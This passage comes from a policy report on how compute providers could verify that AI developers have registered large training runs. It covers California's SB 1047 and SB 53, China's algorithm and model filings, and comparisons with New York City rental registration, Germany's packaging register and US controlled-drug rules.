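The definition of a covered model was also awkward for a provider. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators limited it to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so that the compute threshold would not capture ordinary models as computing became cheaper. At the same utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs $140 million in 16-bit precision but $70 million in 8-bit. The bill would have covered only the first, so the provider would have had to ask the customer about precision or treat both runs as covered.

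The assessment would also have had the usual weakness of relying on the customer's word. Mistakes would have been damaging because of the power to shut down a customer's computing, particularly if the customer was also using the cluster to serve the public.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not separately object to the cluster clause in his veto message, so these problems do not explain the veto.

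No published explanation appears to exist for leaving the clause out of SB 53. The most likely reason is the later law's narrower purpose. After the veto, an expert group convened by Newsom recommended more transparency from developers, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around that idea. SB 53 kept protection for whistleblowers but dropped the duties on companies supplying compute. Legislators may have decided that the clause wasn't worth another dispute, although this is a guess.

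### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress could override these laws, and some of its members have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also called for federal legislation to replace conflicting state rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

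The order did not itself cancel any state law. A president generally cannot do that without authority from Congress or the Constitution, so developers still have to comply unless Congress overrides the laws or a court blocks them. The National Law Review's guide, written after 17 November 2026, mentions no lawsuit against the RAISE Act and tells developers to prepare for January. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, which adds to the state's capacity to enforce the law.

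A challenger might argue that New York is regulating training in other states, or that compulsory safety statements violate freedom of speech. The filing duty is probably easier to defend against the free speech argument than the duty to publish a safety framework, because a filing contains mainly names, addresses and owners. But a federal law could remove both duties without a court ruling on either argument.

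Davis Polk explains that under the RAISE Act, DIGIT can accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting. The amended text does not let DIGIT accept a federal filing in place of the disclosure statement. If Congress created a national register without overriding state law, a large developer could have to file with both governments, and a provider would have two records to check.

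## Checking an algorithm or model filing in China

In China, a company that offers an AI service to the public generally has to put it on record with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. The regulator publishes part of that record, so a compute provider can confirm a Chinese filing more easily than an EU notice. But the duty to file applies to services offered to the public, so a developer can train a model of any size before it has to file anything.

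### Two filings and a lighter registration

China has two filing procedures, and one product may need both. Algorithm filing records how an online service works and how its operator controls the risks. Model filing is a review of the large generative model behind the service. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed can use a lighter procedure called *dengji*, or local registration.

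Algorithm filing began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms. Regulators extended it to synthetic images, voices and video in January 2023 and to generative AI that August. The rules cover services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", but define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the rules cover every AI service open to the public in China, including services developed abroad. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2026) explains that companies supplying the technology behind synthetic content may also have to file.

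An algorithm filing takes place entirely online. The Guangzhou city government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two stages in which the company first gets its own details approved and then submits the algorithm. The company has to supply a letter of commitment, an account of who is responsible for the algorithm's security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Pi and colleagues also list the business licence, identity documents for the people responsible, and details of the product, including its monthly active users. They describe the review as a procedural check. At the end, the company receives a filing number.

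Model filing is more demanding because officials test the model. The Guangzhou guide gives these steps:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and collects a form.
2. It assesses the model itself, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
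4. The national office carries out its own review, and either issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

The filing documents include a security assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also provide one test account with content filters on and another with them off. Part of the process takes place offline and may involve several rounds of consultation between the company and local officials. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this part.

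| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Public services using a covered algorithm, and some suppliers of the technology | Companies offering the public a generative model that is not yet on file | Companies whose app calls a model already on file |
| Where it goes | National online system | Provincial office, then national office | Local office |
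| Main review | Check of the documents | Check of the documents and tests of the model | Lighter check, with no security assessment report |
| What the company receives | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

A company must report a change to its filed information within ten working days. If it shuts down a recommendation service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing.

A launch number shows a compute provider that the customer runs an app on somebody else's model. If the customer then orders 10,000 chips to train its own model, the launch number does not apply to that model.

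### Why training comes before filing

The main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

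The measures contain no compute threshold, so a small company with a public chatbot may have to file, while a developer that uses 10^26 FLOP on a model for its own research does not. Newer Chinese rules also focus on a service's audience. Since July 2026, operators of AI companions and similar services have had to submit a security assessment at launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Han Kun.

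The testing procedure is the clearest reason a compute provider cannot ask for a model filing before training. A developer has to give officials a working model, which it doesn't have until training is largely finished. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months. At that rate, a developer that starts a 30-day run on 1 March and submits the model on 1 April would receive its filing number around 1 June, two months after returning the chips.

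An algorithm filing can come even later, because Article 24 of the 2022 rules, quoted in the Guangzhou guide, gives a company ten working days from the start of its service to submit one. Pi and colleagues, however, describe filing as a condition of entering the market and write that deploying a service without a number is illegal. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on the wording alone. The stricter one is safer for a generative service, because the model needs its own filing before release, whatever the deadline for the algorithm. Under either account, a developer does not have to file before training.

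The measures' rules on training apply to companies that offer a service. Such a company must use lawful data and lawfully obtained base models, and officials can ask it where its training data came from and how much there was. If it breaks the rules, officials can warn it, order corrections or suspend the service, and other laws may impose further penalties. A developer therefore has good reason to keep records during training, but it does not have to show them to the company that supplies the chips.

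Separate trial measures on the ethics of AI research may apply before a developer has a model to file. They took effect in March 2026 and cover companies as well as universities. Han Kun lists three kinds of project that need review by outside experts, including algorithmic models capable of guiding public opinion. A large language model might qualify, and its developer could have evidence of an ethics review at that earlier stage. But whether a project needs review depends on its purpose and risks, not its size, so a missing review would not show that a large run was unlawful.

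### What DeepSeek's entries show

The developer DeepSeek appears twice in the algorithm register. Pi and colleagues traced the first entry to the batch the regulator published in June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek launched its best-known model in January 2025. DeepSeek was also among the 346 generative AI services that had completed filing by 31 March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

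An algorithm entry does not identify a training run, and the regulator can accept the filing without knowing about one. The June entry therefore does not show that the regulator gave advance approval to the model released in January. The developer could have trained that model before or after the entry appeared, or not trained it at all.

A compute provider that checked DeepSeek in autumn 2024 would have found a genuine entry under the right company, showing that DeepSeek had filed an algorithm. The entry would not have shown whether the government knew of DeepSeek's next model. Even if DeepSeek had been missing from the register, the provider could not have concluded that a training run was unlawful.

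According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, Chinese state media reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax had completed another kind of registration, for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. MiniMax's was reportedly a technology export registration with the Ministry of Commerce and covered some models it had not yet released. A customer that says it is "registered in China" may mean this kind of registration, an algorithm filing, a model filing or a local registration, so the provider needs to ask which.

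### Looking up a customer

A provider first has to choose the right list. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the algorithm register up to November 2025. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, or about 3,900. Only 748 services had completed the separate model filing by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Most of the generative AI services in the algorithm register must therefore have had no model filing of their own, and many presumably use somebody else's model.

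The model list has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed model filing and 955 apps or features had completed local registration by 31 October 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these totals are not counts of models or companies.

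Pi and colleagues found no public interface for searching the algorithm register. The regulator published approved entries in batches of Word documents, so anyone looking for a company had to download the files and combine them. In November 2026, the regulator still announced its model filings through a notice with a linked list and no mention of a search tool. A provider that expects to check regularly would do best to build its own database and update it with each batch.

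The provider may also need to check local lists. Beijing's internet regulator announced 106 new local registrations on 19 November 2026, bringing the city's total to 352, according to Jiemian's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national notice came a day later and covered registrations only up to the end of October, so a provider relying on the national list could miss the latest entries.

An entry in the algorithm register gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, its main purpose and the filing number. The public record omits the technical details that the company submitted. A provider cannot use it to find out how much computation the company used to train a model, where it did the training, or which version it filed.

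Suppose a customer called Star River orders 10,000 chips and gives a filing number. The provider finds the number, but the entry belongs to Star River Education, a subsidiary that runs a homework app. The entry doesn't show whether the parent has filed the model it plans to train. The provider would need the full Chinese name of the company placing the order, the name of the company that will offer the service, and an explanation of how they are connected.

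With large groups, the provider may have the opposite problem of finding too many entries. Tencent had 33 in the algorithm register and ByteDance had 23, while 76% of organisations had only one. ByteDance is easy to find in the register, but its 23 entries may all be unrelated to the training run. Some companies also have a financial reason to file more algorithms. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each one.

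A product's name may also not show who trained the model. Apple Intelligence, Apple's generative AI service, was approved for iPhones in China in July 2026 and registered for tablets and laptops in November. Apple has trained a model for the Chinese market with support from Alibaba, and users will also have access to Alibaba's Qwen model, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). A compute provider that found "Apple Intelligence" on the list could not tell from the name which of these models the entry covered or who had supplied the chips to train it.

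New versions of a model are even harder to trace. The regulator had 1,112 services on file at the end of August 2026, and its notice for the next two months reported a change to one filing. AI companies update their models much more often than that, so either most updates do not count as changes to the filed information or the regulator does not publish them. Either way, a provider cannot treat an old entry as evidence that anyone has filed a new version.

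A model filing is still better evidence than a self-declaration, since officials have tested something. Their main benchmark is a national standard on the safety of generative AI services. The introduction to CSET's English translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, expresses doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Pi and colleagues are also unsure whether the authorities can verify everything companies submit.

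### Why app stores can check filings

Chinese app stores already do something close to a status check. The 2023 rules on synthetic content require them to check whether apps producing this content have completed their security assessments and filings. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

The first well-known case involved licences as well as filings. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The store told the developers that they lacked the permits required to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry, and referred them to the rules on synthetic content. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now require an algorithm filing number before listing a new app.

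The regulator has since put more pressure on intermediaries. In 2025, as part of a national campaign, Shanghai's internet regulator told large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, to remove unauthorised AI products. Unregistered services were one of the campaign's six targets, and it took down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

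A second campaign began in April 2026, and its targets included missing model filings and registrations. In its first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Huawei responded by adding a dedicated check of AI filings and content labels to its app store's review, according to law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals don't show how many products lacked a filing, because both campaigns also pursued other violations. Some removals had nothing to do with filings. For example, MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported that regulators removed a batch of apps in November 2025 for failing to label AI-generated content.

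An app store's task is much easier than a compute provider's, because by the time a developer submits an app, the product exists and the developer should have a number for it. The Cyberspace Administration of China also requires apps already in use to display the model's name and its filing or launch number, either prominently in the app or on its product page. A store can compare that number with the published list and withhold the app until the developer resolves any mismatch.

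Because the filing numbers are public, an app could pass this check by displaying a filed model's number while using a different model. To detect this, the store would need evidence from the model's owner or tests of the app.

### How hosting companies check ICP filings

Web hosts in China have checked a simpler kind of filing for much longer. Under rules from 2005, a hosting company must not connect a website in mainland China to the internet unless the site's operator has completed an internet content provider (ICP) filing, which identifies who is responsible for the site. Commercial sites may also need an ICP licence.

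The operator normally applies through its hosting company, which checks the identity documents and passes the application to the provincial communications authority. Once the authority accepts the filing, the operator receives a number to display on its website. The Cyberspace Administration of China, for example, displays its number at the foot of its web pages, with a link to the industry ministry's filing site. The authorities can fine the operator of an unfiled site, close the site, and penalise a host that connects it.

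This works largely because the host handles the application. The host does not have to trust a screenshot from the customer, and it knows before the site goes live whether the authority has accepted the filing. A notification scheme for training runs could likewise have the developer submit its notice through the compute provider. The developer would then have to trust the provider with the contents of the notice, unless it could encrypt everything except the regulator's confirmation of receipt.

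The ICP check can't replace a check on training, because ICP filing applies to public websites and a developer can use a cluster for a month without putting one online. A filing identifies who runs the customer's website but provides no information about its models. ICP filing is still an early step towards an AI service. Pi and colleagues list an ICP record or licence among the documents that a company needs for an algorithm filing.

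### Whether Chinese cloud companies ask for an AI filing

The generative AI measures do not require a cloud company to see an AI filing before it supplies computing power for training. They mention computing power only in Article 6, which encourages companies to share it, use it efficiently and choose secure and trustworthy sources. It is unclear whether any Chinese cloud company asks for a filing anyway.

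If every cloud company strictly required a model filing before supplying compute, a new developer could not train the model it needs in order to file. Established developers could satisfy the requirement with the filing number of an earlier model, so the rule would stop newcomers without showing that anyone had told the regulator about the new training run.

A cloud company could reasonably ask for the filing when the developer returns to host the finished model, as with the 2024 registry design. Before training, it could ask only whether the developer intends to offer the model to the Chinese public, and record the answer.

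China had no comprehensive AI law as of autumn 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but the government's main planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on one. If that law required developers to report large training runs in advance, Chinese cloud companies could then ask for the filing before supplying chips.

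## Results where sellers must check a buyer's registration

Chinese app stores and web hosts already turn away customers that lack the right filing, but no published figures separate the effect of their checks from that of the authorities' own campaigns. Better evidence comes from New York City's rules on short-term rentals, Germany's packaging register and US controls on medical drugs. Each requires a private company to check whether someone is on a government register before doing business with them. In New York and Germany, these companies are mostly online platforms checking the hosts and retailers who use them. A compute provider would be in much the same position with a developer.

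### New York City's short-term rentals

New York has restricted short lets since the late 1960s. A resident may take up to two paying guests for less than 30 days, but must stay in the home with them. Many hosts ignored this rule. The city estimates that the major booking platforms carried 60,000 illegal listings in 2018 (NYC Office of Special Enforcement, *New Report Sheds Fresh Light on How Local Law 18*, 2025). Local Law 18, adopted in January 2022, required hosts to register with the Office of Special Enforcement and platforms to check that hosts had registered.

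The NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *Final Rules Governing Registration and Requirements for Short-Term Rentals* set out the procedure. The platform sends the city's system the host's name, the street address, the registration number, and the web address or other identifier of the listing. If all four match a valid entry, the system returns a confirmation number that includes the expiry date. A platform may not take a fee for a rental until it has completed this check. It must check again at least once a year, around the expiry date, and whenever it should know that the details have changed. Each month it sends the city the confirmation number for every rental it processed.

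A platform that skips the check faces a penalty of up to $1,500 per transaction, or up to three times its fee if it can document the fee. A host who rents without registering can owe up to $5,000 or three times the revenue, whichever is lower. The platforms fund the system by paying $2.40 per listing per year.

The system compares four details, so copying a neighbour's number is not enough to pass. It is easier to cheat by falsely claiming an exemption or lying when registering. Hotels and similar buildings need no host registration, and Wired reported, according to CityRealty, that many of the listings remaining in autumn 2023 falsely claimed to be exempt. In the year to June 2026, the city revoked 17 registrations and was revoking another 15, all because hosts had made false statements in their applications, according to the NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number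 of New Yorkers Registered to Host* (2026). Until the city found out, a platform would have received a valid confirmation number for each of these hosts.

Short-stay listings on Airbnb fell steeply when New York City began enforcing the check on 5 September 2023. They dropped from 22,500 in early June to 4,600 on 10 September, according to AirDNA data in Skift's *Airbnb's NYC Listings Fall 77%, Big Hotelier Sees 'Tailwind'*. Inside Airbnb, a separate tracker that CityRealty cites, counted 22,434 listings outside hotels in August and 3,227 by 1 October. Airbnb opposes the law but does not dispute the scale of the fall. Charles River Associates' *The Costs of STR Restrictions* (2025), which Airbnb paid for, puts it at around 80%, and Airbnb's *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* puts it at about 92%.

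The city prefers to cite a larger drop, from over 38,000 listings on one site at the start of 2023 to 3,000 registrations in 2025. This comparison is less useful because a listing is not the same as a registration, and the listings may include long lets that never needed registering.

Many hosts stayed on Airbnb but switched to longer stays. In the Brooklyn neighbourhood of Bedford-Stuyvesant, the number of apartments available for short stays fell from nearly 1,000 in summer 2023 to 112 by the time WNYC published *These Bed-Stuy blocks lost 80% of their Airbnbs*. Some of the others had become ordinary leased homes, but many were still on the site with a minimum stay of 30 days, which the law allows.

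AirDNA found the same shift across the city. Hospitality Today's *Airbnb listings continue to fall in NYC* (2023) reports that in October 2023, listings for longer stays were up 37% from a year earlier and listings for short stays were down 34%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with AirDNA's September count, perhaps because the two are based on different definitions of a listing, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

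Other hosts may have left the platforms and continued illegally. Airbnb claimed in January 2024 that hosts had gone "off the grid" (Skift, 2024). This is plausible, but Airbnb has an interest in saying so, and nobody appears to have counted these hosts. The law is still in force. *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push* (Chu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the mayor's administration rejected a request from Airbnb's chief executive to relax the law.

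### Germany's packaging register

German law makes companies pay for recycling the packaging they put on the market. They must enter their details and brand names in a public register called LUCID and, for packaging that usually ends up as household waste, sign a contract with a recycling scheme. Since July 2022, online marketplaces and the fulfilment firms that store and ship goods for online retailers have had to check that sellers have done both. If a seller fails the check, the marketplace must not let it offer its goods and the fulfilment firm must not work for it.

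According to the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), the reason for the change was that online trade had grown quickly and some foreign sellers were not paying for the disposal of their packaging in Germany. A German authority would struggle to pursue hundreds of thousands of small companies abroad, but nearly all of them depend on a few marketplaces.

Marketplaces can check registration automatically through a software connection provided by the Zentrale Stelle Verpackungsregister (ZSVR), which runs the register, and the status it returns is current to the day, according to IHK Ostwestfalen (2022), a regional chamber of commerce. Pult (2022), of the ZSVR, told businesses in *Novellierung des Verpackungsgesetzes* that a company that fails to register faces a fine of up to €100,000 and an automatic ban on selling the packaged goods. Interzero (2022), which sells recycling services,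 warns marketplaces and fulfilment firms that they face penalties of the same size if they do not check.

Registrations rose from about 55,000 before the law took effect in 2019 to roughly 520,000 on 11 July 2022 and later to more than a million, according to Pult and ZSVR's *From 55,000 to 1,000,000*. Nearly 750,000 companies registered for the first time after January 2022, which implies that about 250,000 had registered by then.

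There appears to be no published count of sellers that gave false or borrowed numbers. The ZSVR had identified about 7,500 suspected offences by July 2022 and had referred more than 20,000 to state authorities by the time the register reached a million entries, but neither total counts false numbers separately. A seller could give a genuine company's number, and a marketplace that checked only whether the number was valid would accept it. New York's system avoids this by matching the number to a name, an address and a particular listing.

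Registration also doesn't prove that a company has paid for recycling. According to Pult, by July 2022 recycling contracts covered about 76% of paper and cardboard packaging, up from 50% before the law, and about 74% of light packaging such as plastic. Roughly a quarter was still unpaid for, which is why marketplaces have to check for a contract as well as a registration.

### Controlled drugs in the United States

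Companies that distribute controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and so must the pharmacies they supply. Under section 1301.74 of the federal rules, in the government's online eCFR, before shipping anything, a distributor that does not already know that a buyer is registered must make a "good faith inquiry" with the DEA or the state agency that registers drug handlers.

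This duty is looser than New York's because the distributor can skip the inquiry for a buyer it knows, and the section does not require a confirmation number or any other particular form of answer. The rule is stricter for carfentanil and three other drugs, most of them extremely potent opioids for use on large animals. Before supplying any buyer with one of these drugs for the first time, the distributor must verify with the DEA that the buyer may handle that substance, even if the buyer has a general registration with the state.

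The distributor has the duty to check and could lose its own registration if it fails to do so. Liability can extend further for internet sales, because the Ryan Haight Act of 2008 makes it illegal to aid or abet unauthorised online distribution, as the Drug Enforcement Administration (2020) explains in its rule putting the act into effect.

The opioid epidemic exposed the limits of checking registration. Distributors shipped very large quantities of painkillers to properly registered pharmacies, and state and local governments later sued the distributors over these shipments. If a registered pharmacy that normally orders 5,000 tablets a month starts ordering 100,000, a distributor that checks only the pharmacy's registration will find nothing wrong.

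The same section of the rules separately requires distributors to have a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. The rules count an order as suspicious if it is unusually large, unusually frequent or very different from the buyer's normal pattern. This duty applies whether or not the buyer is registered, which makes the drug rules the clearest official recognition that registration does not show that a buyer is safe.

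### How much of the change came from the check

Listings and registrations changed sharply in New York and Germany, but in both places other things changed along with the seller's check. San Francisco helps separate the effect of the check from the effect of the registration requirement, because hosts there had been required to register for almost three years before the platforms removed those who hadn't.

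| Scheme | Duty to register began | Check took effect | What else changed around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco rentals | February 2015 | January 2018 | Platforms let hosts register through their sites |
| New York City rentals | March 2023, when applications opened | September 2023 | A judge dismissed Airbnb's lawsuit a month earlier |
| German packaging | January 2019 | July 2022 | The duty to register expanded on the same day |

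In San Francisco, few hosts registered at first, according to Tenants Together, a tenants' organisation that supported stricter enforcement. In 2016 the city passed a law requiring platforms to accept only registered hosts. The rental platforms Airbnb and HomeAway sued, then settled in May 2017. Under the settlement, described in the San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement*, the platforms would pass hosts' applications directly to the city and send it a monthly list of listings. If the city told them that a registration was invalid, they would deactivate the listing and cancel future stays. Airbnb's listings fell from about 8,900 in August 2017 to just over 4,000 on the day of the deadline, according to CBS News' *6,000 Short-Term Rentals Disappear From San Francisco Almost Overnight*.

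*How do Short-Term Rental Regulations Affect Market Outcomes?* (Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay, 2024) gives the best independent estimate of the effect. It compares San Francisco with nearby cities that had no such policy, to exclude changes that affected the whole area. Availability on Airbnb fell by 20 to 27%, and nights booked fell by 22 to 31%. These effects are large but much smaller than the halving of listings, probably because many of the deleted listings had seldom been available or booked. New York's 80% figure may likewise overstate how many stays the check prevented.

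The timing in New York also suggests that the registration check caused September's collapse in listings. Hosts could register from March 2023, according to the NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *NYC steps up enforcement of illegal short term rental activity*, yet the two trackers found almost the same number of listings in June and August. Applications surged in August, when hosts feared that the platforms would soon take down their listings, according to Skift's *NYC Enforcement Boss on Short-Term Rental Law*. The city had also announced in the Office's *Registration Law* that the first phase of enforcement would focus on the platforms. It is therefore hard to attribute the collapse to a sudden wave of fines against hosts.

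Pursuing hosts directly has some effect. In *Platform, Anonymity, and Illegal Actors*, Jia and Wagman (2018) studied two enforcement events in Manhattan, years before the platforms had to check anything. After each one, prices for entire homes rose and vacancies fell, which suggests that some illegal hosts had withdrawn. Enough direct pressure might also have driven out some of the hosts who left in 2023, but the city would have had to find them one at a time.

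New York's check did much more to stop unregistered rentals than to increase registration. The city had just over 3,500 registered hosts in 2026, compared with more than 22,000 short-stay listings before the check. Most of the hosts who did not register presumably could not, because they wanted to rent out whole apartments or did not live in them. The city approved only 40% of the applications it received in the year to June 2025. Of the applications it refused the following year because the applicant had not made corrections, 74% lacked proof that the applicant lived in the home.

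Germany is the better test of whether a check makes companies register, because nearly any company can register by filling in the form. But on 1 July 2022 the government both introduced the check and extended registration to transport packaging, reusable packaging and businesses such as bakeries that had bought bags with the recycling already paid for, according to ZSVR's *Statutory amendments enter into force fostering transparency and fairness*. Some of the new entries are therefore companies that previously had no duty to register.

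The new companies' locations help to separate the two causes. More than 400,000 of the nearly 750,000 that registered after January 2022 were from China. These cannot be German pizzerias and bakeries, but they are the kind of seller a marketplace check would affect. Registrations began to accelerate in the last quarter of 2021, before the check became compulsory but while marketplaces were preparing for it. Pult credits the marketplace rules in particular for the increase. The ZSVR has an interest in praising its own scheme and had no comparison group, but the claim is consistent with where and when companies registered. The check probably accounts for several hundred thousand registrations, though nobody has measured this properly.

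A duty to register can fail badly when nobody enforces it. Guha and colleagues cite a study of US clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database or risk penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Sponsors had broken the reporting rules in almost 55% of the sampled trials, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. No drug distributor or online platform could refuse these sponsors something they needed.

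The drug rules cannot show whether requiring sellers to check a buyer's registration makes a difference. The section that requires distributors to inquire about registration dates from 1971, and there is no later period for comparison in which buyers had to register but distributors did not have to check.

### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

New York built its system for thousands of hosts and Germany built its for a million companies, but a register of large training runs would have very few entries. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its proposed reporting threshold. Checks would be easier because an official could answer each query by hand. This makes the carfentanil rule a better model than a software connection. Few customers order substances like carfentanil, a mistake could be disastrous, and the seller must ask the regulator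 directly before the first shipment.

The small number of developers also changes what counts as success. Removing four-fifths of its short-stay listings is a good result for New York, since the remaining fifth does about a fifth of the harm. But if ten developers planned very large runs and a check caught eight of them, the two it missed could account for most of the harm. Ten companies are also too few to measure a check's effect as Bibler and colleagues did with thousands of listings.

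A booking platform loses a small commission when it turns away a host, while a compute provider that refuses a 10^25 FLOP run loses about $14 million. New York's flat maximum penalty of $1,500 would be trivial in comparison, but its alternative penalty of three times the fee would come to $42 million, enough to make a provider take the check seriously.

New York's time limits would also need to change. The law does not presume that a platform knows about a revoked registration until 15 business days after the city e-mails the platform about it. In those three weeks, a run of 10^25 FLOP could finish on 10,000 of the newer chips. The daily updates that German marketplaces receive would suit compute much better.

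Secrecy looks like the greatest obstacle to a similar check for AI training runs. Germany's register is public, and New York publishes its registration numbers, but a developer may not want anyone to know that it is planning a large run. New York's query system offers a possible way around this. The platform submits details it already has, and the system returns only whether they match and when the registration expires. A developer could likewise get a number from the regulator and give it to the compute provider, which would submit it with the customer's name and the size of the order. The regulator would confirm or deny the match without revealing anything else about the model.

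None of the AI registers in the EU, New York State or China was built to answer such a query. New York City's law created the register, the query system and the platforms' duty to check together, and Germany gave its marketplaces an automatic connection to a register that already existed. If a government required compute providers to check registrations without building a way to answer their queries, it would be trying something that neither New York City nor Germany attempted.

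The schemes also differ in what a missing registration means. A New York host or an American pharmacy needs approval before it can lawfully act, whereas an AI developer that has filed no notice may still be compliant. Germany's register is closer to a notification because a company only has to supply its details, but it must still do so before its first sale. A marketplace therefore never has to work out whether a seller will need to register three weeks later.

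For the same reason, the German result is the better guide to what a check on compute might achieve. If notifying takes little effort or money, most developers that had forgotten or neglected to notify would probably do so once they couldn't get chips otherwise. But the marketplace check worked because it reached hundreds of thousands of small foreign sellers that the authorities did not know about. Regulators already know the largest AI developers, so the gain would come mainly from newcomers, and there may be only a handful of those each year.

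A German marketplace also has an advantage over a compute provider because it controls access to customers, and a check at the point of sale is harder to avoid than a check on an input such as compute. A retailer must register to sell to Germans through the marketplace, even if it is based in China. A developer that dislikes a compute provider's questions can train its model in another country and still sell it in the provider's country.

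Developers might also arrange their business to fall just outside the rule, as New York hosts did by switching to 30-day stays. Guha and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, which responded to US export controls by designing slower chips that fell below the limit. They point out that a regulator then has to decide whether such a change defeats the rule or achieves its purpose. A host who switches to monthly lets has arguably done what the city wanted, but a developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has avoided the duty while building almost the same model.

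The drug rules suggest that a compute provider should watch for suspicious orders even from registered developers. But the DEA's signs of a suspicious order would be hard to apply to compute. A distributor can compare a pharmacy's order with the pharmacy's earlier orders and with orders from similar pharmacies. A frontier developer's next run is often its largest yet, and a new developer has no earlier orders, so almost every order for a large training run would be unusual in size. A provider would learn more by comparing the customer's measured use with the use the customer had declared.

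## What proof to ask for and how to test it

A compute provider can ask the customer for a signed statement that it is registered or a copy of its filing or receipt, or look for the customer on a public list. A regulator could offer stronger proof by telling the provider whether a customer is registered, or by giving the developer a signed digital certificate that names the company, the run size and an expiry date. No AI regulator appears to offer either for training runs.

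| Proof | What it proves | How it can mislead | What it discloses | What the regulator must build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's signed statement | A named person made the claim | The person lies, or plans change | Whatever the provider asks about | Nothing |
| Copy of a filing or receipt | A genuine receipt shows that something reached the regulator | The customer edits the copy or never sends the filing | The filing's contents, to the provider | A receipt for each filing |
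| Entry on a public list | The regulator recorded a company, model or service | The entry covers an earlier model | The registration, to everyone | A list that it updates often |
| Yes-or-no answer | The regulator has a matching record that day | The names don't match, or the record changes later | The order, to the regulator | A query service and rules on who may ask |
| Signed certificate | The regulator issued it for this company and run size | The developer gave false facts, or the regulator has since revoked it | The planned run, to the provider | An issuing system, signing keys and a way to revoke |

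A provider needs a signed statement from the developer, even though it is the easiest of these proofs to fake, because it can cover facts that no register contains, such as how much computation the developer has already used on the same model elsewhere. A useful statement gives the planned total in FLOP, the regulators the developer has notified and when, and the reason any other duty does not apply. The provider can't test a general claim such as "We comply with all applicable AI laws." McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give similar contractual warranties to large companies that use their finished models. A warranty lets the provider claim damages for a false statement, but the run may be over by then.

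The provider can ask for a copy of the filing and check the company name, date and compute estimate against the order. It can also watch on a video call as the customer logs in to the regulator's portal and opens the filing, which makes forgery harder. However, the provider may then see security measures and technical details it doesn't need to know.

A provider that can check a public list doesn't have to trust the customer's copy of the registration. But under McKernon and colleagues' design, developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, so an entry could be almost six months out of date.

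A direct answer from the regulator is more current, provided that the question is specific. If the provider asks only whether the company is registered, the answer may be yes because of a model from two years ago. The provider should instead ask whether the company has given notice of a run of the planned size and start month. The public search tool that McKernon and colleagues propose suits finished products, but a competitor could use it to check every week whether a rival had registered something new. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a code that only the developer can hand out, much as New York's rental system requires the host's registration number.

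### How a certificate would work

Technical standards for a certificate already exist, although nobody wrote them for AI registration. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published one for "verifiable credentials" in May 2025. That standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2025), describes an issuer that makes claims about a subject, a holder that keeps the credential, and a verifier that checks it. Here the regulator would be the issuer, the developer the holder, and the compute provider the verifier.

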